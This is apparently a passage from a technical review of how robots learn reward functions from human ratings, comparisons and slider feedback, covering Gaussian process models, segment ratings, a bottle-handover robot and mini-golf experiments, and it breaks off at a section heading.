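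Choosing ratings to improve one policy may also make the reward model less reusable. The robot is unlikely to request ratings of grasps or swings that its current policy avoids, even if a different object or a damaged joint would later make them relevant. Daniel and colleagues didn't test this, since the ratings they reused for the pestle came from trials that used probability of improvement. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with demonstrations instead of ratings, proposes different acquisition functions for learning the reward and for producing a good policy.

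*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) presents a method for personalising wearable robots that tries to serve both aims. It also estimates the result of a query before making it and fits a Gaussian process reward to outcomes. But it learns to predict outcomes from control parameters as well, so it can consider attempts that nobody has made yet. It values a query by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty over a set of possible policies, rather than by its effect on the next update.

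With simulated users who compared pairs of outcomes, this method needed about 413 comparisons to predict preferences with 10% error. Choosing the comparisons that gave the most information about the reward took 563, and choosing them at random took 958. The two active methods led to similarly good policies when the robot's options stayed the same. When Park and Collins restricted half of the control parameters in 210 ways and reused the learned models to find new policies, their method came closest to the best achievable reward. They have not yet tested it on people.

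## Rating segments of a movement instead of the whole

Expected policy divergence helps a robot choose which rollout to have rated, but the person still gives the whole rollout one number. Suppose an arm moves for eight seconds, passes through the right place after three and then drifts off course. A score of 4 out of 10 doesn't show which part was at fault. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a movement contributed to its score.

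Daniel and colleagues mostly avoided this problem when they trained an arm to pass through a via-point, a position that its tip must reach at a given moment. The reward model's input was the distance between the tip and the via-point, so the engineer had already specified which position and moment mattered. In his 2017 master's thesis at Delft, Olsthoorn did not give his reward models this information, so they had to learn from the ratings which part of the movement mattered.

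Mistakes in credit assignment also produce reward functions that fail outside the data used to fit them, according to *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), which studies comparisons instead of ratings. If every well-rated rollout happened to finish high, for example, a model might credit the high finish and undervalue a good movement that ends low.

### One Gaussian process or four

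Olsthoorn cut each eight-second movement into four equal segments. He described each segment by the mean horizontal and vertical position of the arm's tip and, in some experiments, by the variance of each position. None of these features refers to the goal.

His first reward model is a single Gaussian process that takes the features of all four segments. The person rates whole movements, and the fitted length scales should become long for segments that don't affect the ratings. His second model has a separate Gaussian process for each segment, and the person rates one segment at a time. The predicted reward of a movement is then the sum

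R(τ) = f₁(o₁) + f₂(o₂) + f₃(o₃) + f₄(o₄),

where oᵢ lists the features of segment i. The software calculates the expected policy divergence for every segment of every rollout in the batch and asks about the segment with the highest value.

| Reward model | Features | Inputs per process | Hyperparameters per process | Ratings before learning starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One process | Means | 8 | 10 | 8 |
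| One process | Means and variances | 16 | 18 | 8 |
| Four processes | Means | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Four processes | Means and variances | 4 | 6 | 32 |

The single process has to fit many length scales to few ratings. The four processes are simpler, but each needs its own ratings, so the eight initial rollouts require 32 scores.

The single process also has trouble combining good parts from different rollouts, because its kernel multiplies the similarities of the segments. If two rollouts have identical second segments but their fourth segments are three length scales apart, the correlation between their rewards is only 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing about one from a rating of the other.

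*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a third option that Olsthoorn didn't test. It assumes that the total reward is a sum of unknown rewards for the parts, and infers those rewards from labels for whole trajectories. The method works because a sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. The paper uses binary labels from comparisons, but the same algebra applies to ratings. With independent processes for the segments, the covariance matrix of the whole-movement ratings is

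K = K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄ + βI,

and the predicted reward of a new segment i is kᵢᵀK⁻¹r, where kᵢ lists its kernel values with the same segment of each rated rollout.

For example, suppose a movement has two segments, each of which the robot can do well or badly, and the good and bad versions are too far apart for the kernel to connect them. The person gives 0 to a movement with two bad segments and 1 to each movement with one good segment, but hasn't rated a movement with two good segments. A single process predicts 0 for that movement, the same as before any ratings. The additive model, with a signal variance of 1 per segment and β = 0.1, predicts 1.74. It does this without segment ratings, but relies on the person's score being roughly a sum over the segments.

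### The arm and the two raters

The simulated arm had two joints. The policy used a dynamic movement primitive to generate a path for the tip, as it had for the five-joint arm. Separate software converted the path to joint angles and moved the arm, with some tracking error.

For policy search, Olsthoorn replaced REPS with black-box policy improvement, or PIBB. Each round used five new rollouts and five old ones selected by their predicted reward, and every experiment finished within 250 rollouts. PIBB gives each rollout a weight proportional to

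exp(10 (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)),

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest predicted rewards in the batch. For predicted rewards of 900, 700, 500 and 300, the best rollout gets a weight of 0.96. REPS gave it 0.64 even under the loose limit in the earlier example. As with REPS, the weights depend only on how the predicted rewards in a batch compare, so small errors in the reward model matter more once the rollouts have become similar.

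The programmed rater scored the via-point as the negative distance between the tip and the target at the required moment. A second goal was a via-plane, a flat surface that the tip had to follow during the last segment. The rater scored this as the negative sum of squared distances from the plane. Gaussian noise added to the scores simulated human error.

Olsthoorn did the rating himself, from graphs rather than by watching an arm move. One window showed the tip's horizontal and vertical position over time and its path in space, together with the target and the mean position in each segment. A similar window showed single segments. Both displayed previously rated rollouts in the background to help him score consistently. Olsthoorn cites the psychologist George Miller's finding that people judging two-dimensional stimuli can transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, or roughly 3 to 15 distinguishable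 levels.

### A single via-point

The first task had one via-point, in the second segment, and the reward models used only mean positions. The results for the programmed rater are averages over twenty runs, with standard deviations, while those for the human rater come from one run per reward model.

| Rater | Reward model | Total ratings | Final distance from the via-point (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
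| Programmed | One process | 20.5 | 1.50 ± 1.21 |
| Programmed | Four processes | 40.4 | 2.30 ± 2.08 |
| Person | One process | 25 | 0.90 |
| Person | Four processes | 42 | 0.68 |
| None (exact formula as reward) | None | 0 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |

Segment ratings doubled the number of questions without any sign of better accuracy from the programmed rater. The extra questions all came at the start. After the initial ratings, the four processes needed about 8 more and the single process about 12. Three of the segments had no goal in them, so 24 of the 32 initial ratings could show only that those segments didn't matter. (A segment may be quicker to judge than a whole movement, so the totals don't measure effort exactly.)

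Both learned rewards were far less accurate than the exact formula. One reason is that a mean position doesn't determine where the tip was at a particular moment. A tip that rises steadily from 40 to 60 centimetres during a segment has the same mean height as one that falls from 60 to 40, but a quarter of the way through they are 10 centimetres apart. The Gaussian process has to treat the resulting difference in score as noise, even if the rater makes no mistakes.

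The features also limited what the person could teach. The arm learned to approach the via-point from above, because the movement primitive pulled it towards an end position below. Olsthoorn considered an approach from below more elegant, but ratings could not reliably teach it, because the mean positions contain no information about direction.

Olsthoorn concludes that a person can outperform the programmed rater on this task by making scores fall off more steeply around the target. The fitted rewards did have steeper peaks, and under PIBB a steep peak gives even more weight to the closest rollout. But each human run was less than one standard deviation better than the programmed average, so luck could explain the difference. He also raised the threshold for requesting a rating in the human runs to allow for noisier scores, which makes the comparison less direct.

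### A point and a plane

The second task combined the via-point with the via-plane in the last segment. The table gives the plane error as the sum of squared distances multiplied by 1,000. This sum depends on how many time steps the segment contains, so it is useful only for comparing rows.

| Features | Rater | Reward model | Total ratings | Distance from the via-point (cm) | Plane error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
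| Means | Programmed | One process | 45.1 | 4.18 ± 5.09 | 4.9 ± 5.7 |
| Means | Programmed | Four processes | 52.2 | 2.00 ± 1.14 | 8.3 ± 5.4 |
| Means | Person | One process | 41 | 0.62 | 2.8 |
| Means | Person | Four processes | 38 | 1.70 | 5.6 |
| Means and variances | Programmed | One process | 49.5 | 2.79 ± 1.35 | 1.7 ± 1.6 |
| Means and variances | Programmed | Four processes | 54.1 | 2.35 ± 1.45 | 1.0 ± 1.5 |
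| Means and variances | Person | One process | 37 | 0.13 | 36.9 |
| Means and variances | Person | Four processes | 59 | 1.67 | 10.0 |
| None | Exact formula as reward | None | 0 | 1.68 ± 1.34 | 0.17 ± 0.19 |

With mean positions and the programmed rater, the single process did much worse on the via-point than it had when that was the only goal. Its predictions were often too high and needed large corrections during training. The four processes came close to the via-point accuracy that the arm reached with the exact formula. According to the thesis text, they were better at both goals, but its table shows a larger plane error for them. Neither difference is large compared with the spread between runs. The plots for the single process show only "succeeded runs", and the thesis doesn't report how many failed.

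Adding the variances had a clearer effect. For a plane at height p, the mean squared distance over a segment is

(1/n) Σₜ (yₜ − p)² = (ȳ − p)² + Var(y),

where ȳ is the mean height. The programmed score for the plane is therefore an exact function of the mean and the variance, and a model that sees only the mean misses the second term. With both features, the plane error fell by about two thirds for the single process and by almost nine tenths for the four processes, at a cost of two to four extra ratings. The via-point error also fell for the single process, though it rose slightly for the four.

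### Where the person did worse

The same features didn't help the human rater. With variances included, his plane errors were about 22 times the programmed rater's average for the single process and 10 times for the four processes. Olsthoorn thinks this happened because the ratings had become too complicated. Some movements were very flat at the end but at the wrong height, and rewarding them for flatness felt wrong. The programmed rater, by contrast, gives the same score to a path that stays exactly 10 centimetres above the plane as to one that varies around the plane with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The rating window didn't help either, since it marked each segment's mean but not its variance. Olsthoorn suggests adding plots that show the variance.

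The single process made this harder because he had to combine two goals in one grade. Of all the runs in the table, its human run with variances came closest to the via-point but had by far the worst plane error. We would expect this if the via-point had dominated his scores, though one run isn't enough to establish that.

Luck may also explain part of the apparent harm from adding variances. Olsthoorn writes that the two human runs with mean positions went exceptionally well and that his other trials did not all match them. Sometimes a queried rollout hit a goal precisely and he gave it a much higher score than any before. The policy then converged on that spike in the reward. Comparing such lucky runs with ordinary ones would show a decline even if the new features made no difference. The decline also isn't consistent outside the plane errors. With variances added, the single process came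 closer to the via-point and used four fewer ratings.

### Putting segments on one scale

Rating one segment at a time lets the rater concentrate on one goal, but the scores for different segments must share a scale. When a single Gaussian process learns from whole movements, the rater can score from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 1000, because PIBB rescales the predictions. With separate processes, if the rater scored the via-point out of 100 and the plane out of 5, the plane would barely affect the sum of the predictions. The rater still sets the relative importance of the two goals, as an engineer would when writing a formula, but does so through the ratings.

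The choice of queries can make an imbalance worse. In the human run with mean positions, the four-process model's queries covered only the last segment during the first half of training, then moved to the second. With variances included, most queries concerned the second segment, and too few concerned the plane. Olsthoorn found that the neglected segments were always those with low ratings, whether or not they needed improvement. Expected policy divergence probably causes this. A segment with small scores contributes little to the total, so an imagined rating there hardly changes the policy, and the software doesn't request the ratings that could correct its low value. He proposes adding some random queries, letting the person assign weights to segments, or letting the person interrupt and choose a segment to rate.

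He considers the number of ratings practical because it rarely exceeded 50, and he contrasts it with roughly 1,000 evaluations for the earlier grasping work. But Daniel and colleagues report only 6 to 27 ratings per grasping trial, fewer than most of his runs needed.

### Whether more questions should help

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. They divided each rollout into m equal segments and measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. When the learner received the noisy sum of rewards in each segment, increasing m hardly reduced the regret. The learner gets more numbers, but each covers less of the movement, and the two effects cancel because only the total reward matters for choosing a policy. A person would therefore have to give m ratings per rollout instead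 of one, for almost no reduction in regret.

The result changes if the person can give only a thumbs up or down. In Du and colleagues' model, the probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + exp(−R)), where R is the total reward of whatever is being rated. A good rollout with a total reward of 10 and a mediocre one with 8 would both get a thumbs up more than 99.9% of the time. If each were divided into five segments with equal reward, about 88% of the good rollout's segments and 83% of the mediocre one's would get a thumbs up, a difference that is much easier to detect. Du and colleagues prove that the regret contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as the segments get shorter, and their simulation results are consistent with this.

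Olsthoorn's numerical ratings are closer to the first case, and he too found little benefit from segments. But the theory assumes that errors accumulate with every time step, so the noise in a score grows in direct proportion to the length of the movement being scored. Human errors may not follow this pattern. If people are inconsistent because they have to balance two goals in one grade, segment ratings could help more than the theory predicts.

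*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to problems with very many states and to segments of unequal length. For thumbs-up feedback, equal segments gave the best guarantee. This supports Olsthoorn's equal division only loosely, because he used numerical ratings and his goals happened to fit the segments. The via-point lay inside one segment and the plane filled another. If the arm had to follow a plane from the middle of one segment to the middle of the next, each Gaussian process would cover only half of the task, mixed with irrelevant movement.

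## Comparisons alongside or in place of ratings: bottle handover and mini-golf

To rate a rollout, a person has to turn an impression into a number. It is often easier to watch two rollouts and say which was better. A Gaussian process can learn a latent reward from ratings, comparisons or both, but researchers disagree about which makes better use of a person's time.

### How much an answer conveys

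Daniel and colleagues argue that ratings can convey more information than comparisons. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. They cite experiments by Hake and Garner (1951) and a survey by Miller (1956), according to which people who judge a stimulus on one dimension can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits. (Olsthoorn mistakenly gives this range for two-dimensional stimuli.) Ratings also show how strong a preference is. If one pair of grasps deserves ratings of 900 and 850 and another deserves 900 and −500, a comparison gives the same answer for both pairs. This difference matters in policy search because the weight of each attempt depends on how far apart the predicted rewards are.

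Critics of ratings argue that people compare behaviours more reliably than they score them. Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues make this argument in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, although one of them, Jan Peters, also worked on the original rating experiments. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) go further in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, suggesting that learning from ratings may be infeasible in many applications because people find it difficult to assign reward values at all.

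The psychological figures don't settle this. Hake and Garner's participants read the position of a pointer, which has a correct value, whereas someone rating a grasp has to weigh several qualities at once and has no correct score to match. The figures also describe how many levels a person can tell apart, not whether that person would give the same grasp the same score an hour later.

Ratings can be a good deal noisier than comparisons and still be more informative. Suppose two outcomes have independent latent rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1 before any feedback, and the typical error in judging either one is √0.1, or 0.32, as in the earlier worked example. Ratings of both outcomes then provide ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.1) = 1.73 bits about the difference between their rewards, while a comparison with the same errors provides about 0.69 bits. If scoring is harder than comparing, the ratings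 will contain larger errors, and their advantage disappears once the typical error reaches 0.79, about 2.5 times the error in the comparison. The exact ratio depends on the settings.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a change in the rater's standards violates that assumption. Suppose a rater becomes stricter and takes 0.5 off every score in the second half of a session. The scores for early and late attempts of equal quality then differ by 0.5, and averaging more ratings won't remove the gap. If the rater instead compares two consecutive attempts, the same standard applies to both and the shift cancels.

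### A robot that hands over a bottle

In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) let people give both ratings and comparisons. Their robot had to hand a 1.5-litre water bottle to someone walking or running past. People have a lot of practice at receiving things, so they can judge whether a handover is comfortable even though nobody has a good formula for it.

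A robot arm with seven joints and a three-fingered hand held the bottle, and a depth camera tracked the person's right hand. The policy controlled seven numbers:

- three stiffness values, one for each direction, which determine how hard the arm resists a push away from its planned path
- one stiffness value for all rotations of the hand
- the slope of the finger controller, which determines how much of the bottle's weight the person must take before the fingers open
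- the distance at which the robot starts moving towards the person's hand
- the shorter distance at which it stops relying on the camera and predicts the hand's path instead.

The context s was the speed of the person's hand, typically between 0.1 and 1 metre per second. The policy was a Gaussian distribution with mean a + As, so each control parameter could change in proportion to the speed. A started at zero, so the initial policy was the same for someone running as for someone standing still.

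After a handover, the person either scored it from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than the previous one. People mostly gave scores to very good and very bad handovers, presumably because they were sure of the number in those cases. The scores therefore give the model little information about the middle of the scale, where it has to rely on comparisons.

### One latent reward for both kinds of answer

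The model assumes a single latent reward R behind both kinds of answer. For scores, it assumes Gaussian errors as before, here with variance σᵣ². For comparisons, it assumes that the person forms a noisy impression of each handover, with error variance σₚ², and prefers the one that made the better impression. The difference between the two errors has variance 2σₚ², so the probability of preferring handover i to handover j is

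P(i preferred to j) = Φ((Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / (√2 σₚ)),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Statisticians call this a probit model. With σₚ = 0.32, a person would prefer the better of two equally good handovers half the time, of course, and would pick the better one 87% of the time if the rewards differed by 0.5.

With scores alone, the posterior is the exact Gaussian process from the earlier derivation. A comparison spoils this, because multiplying a Gaussian by Φ doesn't produce another Gaussian. The result is lopsided. It nearly rules out large differences in the wrong direction but hardly limits differences in the right one. Kupcsik and colleagues therefore use the Laplace approximation, which finds the peak of the true posterior and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The peak minimises

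J(R) = −Σ log Φ(zᵢ) + (1/2σᵣ²) Σ (rⱼ − Rⱼ)² + ½ RᵀK⁻¹R.

The first sum covers the comparisons, where zᵢ is the scaled reward difference inside Φ. The second covers the scores rⱼ. The last term comes from the Gaussian process prior, where K is the kernel matrix without noise. The paper omits the ½ from this term, which would halve the prior variance. For fixed hyperparameters, J is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

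The worked example with two grasps shows how the answers combine. It keeps θ₀ = θ₁ = 1 and uses an error variance of 0.1 for both scores and impressions.

| Feedback | Predicted reward of outcome 1 | Predicted reward of outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of −0.5 and 0.8 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| "Outcome 2 is better" | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rating of 0.8 for outcome 2 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Rating of 0.8 for outcome 2 and "outcome 2 is better" | 0.17 | 0.74 |

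With only the comparison, the model places the two rewards symmetrically around zero, because the comparison gives no evidence that both grasps are good or both are bad. A single rating sets the level, but it also raises the predicted reward for the poor grasp nearby. Adding the comparison lowers that prediction by 0.27 and barely changes the one for the rated grasp. One score and one comparison still don't show how bad outcome 1 was, whereas the rating of −0.5 did.

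The Laplace approximation noticeably affects the second row, where the predicted rewards differ by 0.47 but the exact posterior mean of the difference is 0.63. The approximation uses the peak of the posterior, which isn't at the mean when the distribution is lopsided. Bıyık and colleagues mention expectation propagation, which is more accurate but slower, and also choose the Laplace approximation for its speed.

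### Practice on predicted handovers

Kupcsik and colleagues gave their model the context and the control parameters rather than outcome features such as fingertip forces, so it can predict a reward for a handover that never took place. Before each policy update, the software drew 500 combinations of hand speed and control parameters, predicted their rewards and ran contextual REPS on the predictions. After an initial 40 handovers, ten new ones between updates were enough.

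This saves robot trials but requires more human feedback. The model has eight inputs, and two handovers that differ by half a length scale in each have a correlation of 0.37. Two grasps that differ by the same amount in each of five fingertip forces have a correlation of 0.54. The person also evaluated 40 handovers before the first update, more than any of the grasping trials needed in total. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but with this kernel we would expect more inputs to require more feedback.

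The answers are also harder to reuse. A stiffness that suits this arm and a full bottle may be wrong for a lighter arm or an empty cup, and the model contains nothing that would carry over. Outcome features were available in principle, since the robot had a force sensor in its wrist and the researchers described the preferred handovers in terms of contact force, jerk and duration.

Kupcsik and colleagues also set the prior mean to zero, although the rating scale starts at 1. Unless the software centres the scores, which the paper doesn't mention, the model predicts a score below the worst possible rating for unfamiliar control parameters, so the search stays close to handovers the person has already experienced. This is safe for a robot that touches people, but it limits what the robot can discover.

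### What the handover robot learned

All trials took place on the real robot. In five repetitions of the whole learning process, the expected latent reward rose from about 6.8 to about 8. The table compares the average learned policy with the hand-tuned one.

| Control parameter | Initial value | Learned value | Further change at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational stiffness (Nm/rad) | 2.75 | 1.29 | −0.31 |
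| Stiffness in the person's direction of travel (N/m) | 275 | Almost 100 lower | +56 |
| Stiffness that supports the bottle's weight (N/m) | 450 | 474 | −281 |
| Stiffness in the third direction (N/m) | 275 | Almost 100 lower | −10 |
| Finger slope (1/N) | 2.5 | 3.63 | +0.6 |
| Distance at which the camera is ignored (mm) | 200 | 269 | +46 |
| Distance at which the robot starts to move (mm) | 600 | 541 | +9 |

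After learning, the arm was softer and the fingers opened later. With the learned slope, the fingers stayed still until the person carried about 0.8 of the bottle's weight, compared with half for the initial slope. In fast handovers, the arm gave way much more in the direction that supports the weight, which reduced the forces on the person's hand.

The rise from 6.8 to 8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward model produced both figures from the answers of the person who had trained the robot. The figure could also have risen because that person became more generous. The physical measurements strengthen the evidence. Highly rated handovers to a stationary person took between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, about as long as handovers between two people, while disliked ones typically took one to two seconds because the robot didn't let go. But the researchers tested only one object with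 a small number of people. They also didn't train the robot with scores alone or comparisons alone, so the experiment shows that the mixture works but not what each kind of answer contributed.

### Grasping with comparisons

Pinsler and colleagues tried to reduce the number of both robot trials and human answers needed. Their 2018 paper uses two Gaussian processes. The first learns from comparisons and takes outcomes as its input, like the model for the box. The second takes the context and control parameters as its input and learns from the first model's predictions for every rollout, including those nobody compared. The robot can then predict an attempt's reward before making it, and the person's answers only have to cover a few outcome features.

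They tested this on a simulated arm that throws a ball at a target on hilly ground, from either the left or the right side. The outcome features were the ball's initial speed and the distance by which it missed. After 500 rollouts, the robot chose the better side 97% of the time, compared with 75% when a single model learned directly from context and control parameters, as in the handover system. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that outcome features help a robot learn more from each human answer.

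The robot asked for a comparison only if the expected change in the outcome model exceeded a threshold. A comparison has two possible answers, so the software can calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence each would cause and average the two, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In 200 rollouts, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the number of questions from about 60 to about 10 and the final reward from about 2.05 to 1.85.

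A simulated hand learned three types of grasp on several objects, starting from 12 demonstrations of each type. The success rate, averaged over three runs, rose from 58% to 89% after 250 rollouts. The outcome features included the change in the object's orientation. In the cardboard-box experiment, the fingertip forces could reflect this change only indirectly.

Pinsler and colleagues chose comparisons because people are supposed to give them more reliably than ratings, but in both experiments a formula with Gaussian noise produced all the answers, with no human participants. The errors were therefore exactly those that the probit model assumes. Pinsler and colleagues also didn't run a version with ratings. The results support the two-model design, and they would probably look similar if the formula had produced ratings instead.

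### Choosing which pair to show

Bıyık and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to comparisons alone and focused mainly on choosing which pairs to compare. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the level of the reward. They therefore modified the kernel so that one arbitrarily chosen outcome always has a reward of zero. This doesn't affect policy search with REPS, which gives the same result when a constant is added to every reward.

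Their acquisition function estimates how many bits of information about the reward function the answer will provide:

gain = h(p) − E[h(Φ((f₁ − f₂) / (√2 σ)))],

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answer, with p for its predicted probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew the true rewards f₁ and f₂, and it is large when the person could hardly tell the two apart. The best question is therefore one that the model can't predict but the person can easily answer. The table gives three examples, with σ² = 0.1.

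| Pair of trajectories | Predicted difference | Variance of the difference | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty due to the person | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A clear winner | 2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two unfamiliar trajectories | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The published approximation uses a noise variance of 2σ² in the first term but effectively σ² in the second. It can assign a question up to a quarter of a bit of information even when the reward difference is already known exactly and the correct value is zero. The second term is therefore worth deriving again before reimplementing the method.

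In the simulations, programmed raters compared pairs of trajectories in two tasks. Four features described the trajectories of a car, and two described those of a robot that hits a falling capsule into a basket. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted the rater's answers better than a linear model. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Learning was faster with selected pairs than with random ones.

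Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a swimming robot. Its ten features were the averages of its states and motor torques, used without selecting among them. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still performed worse than the linear model after 200 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of features.

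The longer paper also tests a shortcut for cases where the robot needs only one good trajectory. Each pair includes the trajectory with the highest predicted reward, so the software chooses only the other one. With 1,000 candidate trajectories, this cut the time to choose a question from about 83 seconds to 0.12. The shortcut found good trajectories sooner for the car and the swimmer, although the full method eventually did better for the car. But the shortcut's reward models were poor at predicting comparisons in general, so the full method is probably the safer choice for a robot that will reuse the reward on another object, as the hand did with the pestle.

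### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

Ten people then taught a real robot arm a variant of mini-golf. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot, and these two numbers were the only inputs to the reward model. There were eight targets, and each person privately gave them different values from 2 to 9. The robot wasn't given the values or the targets' locations. Each person answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods, plus five random ones to test the predictions. Finally, they watched the shot that each method ranked highest and rated it from 1 to 9.

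| Reward model and choice of pairs | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, selected pairs | 74% ± 4 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random pairs | 62% ± 6 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear model, selected pairs | 62% ± 7 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, and the first method was significantly better than the other two on both measures (p < 0.05). The linear model was poorly suited to this task because it can only favour faster or slower shots and a more leftward or rightward angle. Its best shot therefore always lies at a corner of the possible range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. The comparison with random questions, missing from the experiments on the five-joint arm, is more informative, and it shows clearly that selecting the questions helped real people to teach the robot.

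An accuracy of 74% is modest when guessing would give 50%, but fifteen comparisons don't provide enough information to do much better. Eight targets can be ranked in 40,320 ways, so identifying the right ranking takes 15.3 bits, and fifteen comparisons provide at most 15. The robot also had to discover which shots reach which target.

Mini-golf is an odd task for arguing that people can't assign reward values, because every participant had written down a number for each target before the first question and could have reported it whenever the ball hit that target. Each score distinguishes eight levels, or three bits. The participants also had no trouble rating the final shots from 1 to 9, and the researchers used those ratings to show that their method worked. Ratings may well have taught this robot faster. The study shows that comparisons are enough for a task with two features, and the longer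 paper notes that the method could easily include numerical evaluations where available.

### Asking how much better

A slider is a compromise between ratings and comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two trajectories and let them move a slider towards the one they preferred, further for a stronger preference. The answer ψ runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. Up to a limit, the model assumes that ψ is proportional to the difference in reward, plus Gaussian noise. The answer therefore shows how strong the preference is, as a rating does, while a general change in the person's standards still cancels out, as in a comparison. The paper uses a linear reward model, but the same answers could train a Gaussian process.

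In a driving simulation with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice between "first", "second" and "about equal". They measured alignment, which is 1 when the learned feature weights are proportional to the true ones. After 20 informative questions, alignment was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice. With random questions, the figures were 0.75 and 0.64.

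They then asked people to teach a robot how to serve a drink, with 18 participants in one experiment and 14 in another. After ten questions, the models trained on slider answers predicted further answers significantly better than those trained on three-way choices (p < 0.001), though the main test used slider answers, which may have favoured the slider-trained models. Participants rated the final trajectories about equally. The three-way choice scored slightly higher when the questions were random, and the slider when they were informative, but neither difference was significant. Participants found the three-way choice easier (p < 0.01) and did not consider the slider more expressive.

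The noise in these answers shows that the number of positions on a scale, which sets its channel capacity, is a poor guide to how much the robot learns from each answer. The slider had 21 positions, which could in theory convey 4.4 bits. In the simulation, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but after pilot trials with real people Wilde and colleagues set it to 0.35. If the true preferences are spread evenly along the slider, noise of that size limits each answer to less than 0.95 bits, compared with about 2.5 bits for the simulated users. Some of this noise probably reflects preferences that a linear reward can't describe, so the people may have been more consistent than the 0.35 figure implies.

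### The missing experiment

A direct test would have the same people train the same Gaussian process twice, once with ratings and once with comparisons. No such experiment seems to have appeared by 2026, although researchers have compared the two kinds of feedback for neural network reward models.

Recent work on handover has adopted comparisons. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot's movements on 1,000 handovers between people, then used 20 rounds of comparisons and a Gaussian process to tune stiffness, damping, the force needed to release the object and how far ahead the robot predicts. In 29 of 40 responses, participants preferred the tuned robot to one with random settings. Eight people gave five responses each, so the responses are not independent, and random settings are a weak baseline. The result confirms that comparisons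 can tune four parameters quickly, though a few scores from 1 to 10 might have done so as well.

A fair test would also have to define equal effort. Fifteen comparisons, each between two new rollouts, require thirty rollouts, and the person could give thirty ratings in the same robot time. Comparing each rollout with the previous one, as people did with the bottle, takes about half as many rollouts, but the person then has to remember the earlier one and the robot can no longer choose both rollouts in a pair.

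## Learning from ratings with neural networks

With a Gaussian process, an engineer has to choose a few features of each outcome. A neural network can learn a reward from everything the robot measures, such as all its joint angles and velocities, but it usually needs many more ratings. Several recent methods of this kind build on *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023). In that study, the same people also taught simulated robots with ratings and with comparisons for equal lengths of time.

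### Sorting short clips into classes

A person watches a clip of one or two seconds and assigns it to a class, such as "bad", "ok" or "good". A neural network predicts a reward for each time step from the robot's state and action, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's predicted return. The software rescales these predicted returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1.

The method then sets the boundaries between classes to match the share of clips the person put in each class, so a strict rater and a generous one get different boundaries. Suppose a person rated six clips bad, three ok and one good, and the rescaled returns of the ten clips, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The first boundary is halfway between the sixth and seventh returns, at 0.4, and the second is halfway between the ninth and tenth, at 0.85.

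For a clip with rescaled return G, the model gives class i the probability

Q(i) = exp(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(G − Bⱼ)(G − Bⱼ₊₁)),

where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of the class. The product of the two differences is negative only if G lies between them, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant k controls how decisive the model is. For a clip with G = 0.5 in the example, the probabilities of bad, ok and good are 0.34, 0.37 and 0.30 with k = 1, but 0.07, 0.93 and less than 0.01 with k = 30.

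Training minimises the cross-entropy, the sum of −log Q(c) over all clips, where c is the class the person chose. If the person rated a clip as bad, training lowers the rewards the network predicts for that clip's time steps. An ordinary deep reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on the predicted rewards.

The network divides each rating among the time steps automatically, whereas Olsthoorn had to cut movements into segments by hand. But this approach assumes that the value of a clip is a sum over time steps, which suits running better than throwing a ball at a target.

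### Half an hour of each kind of answer

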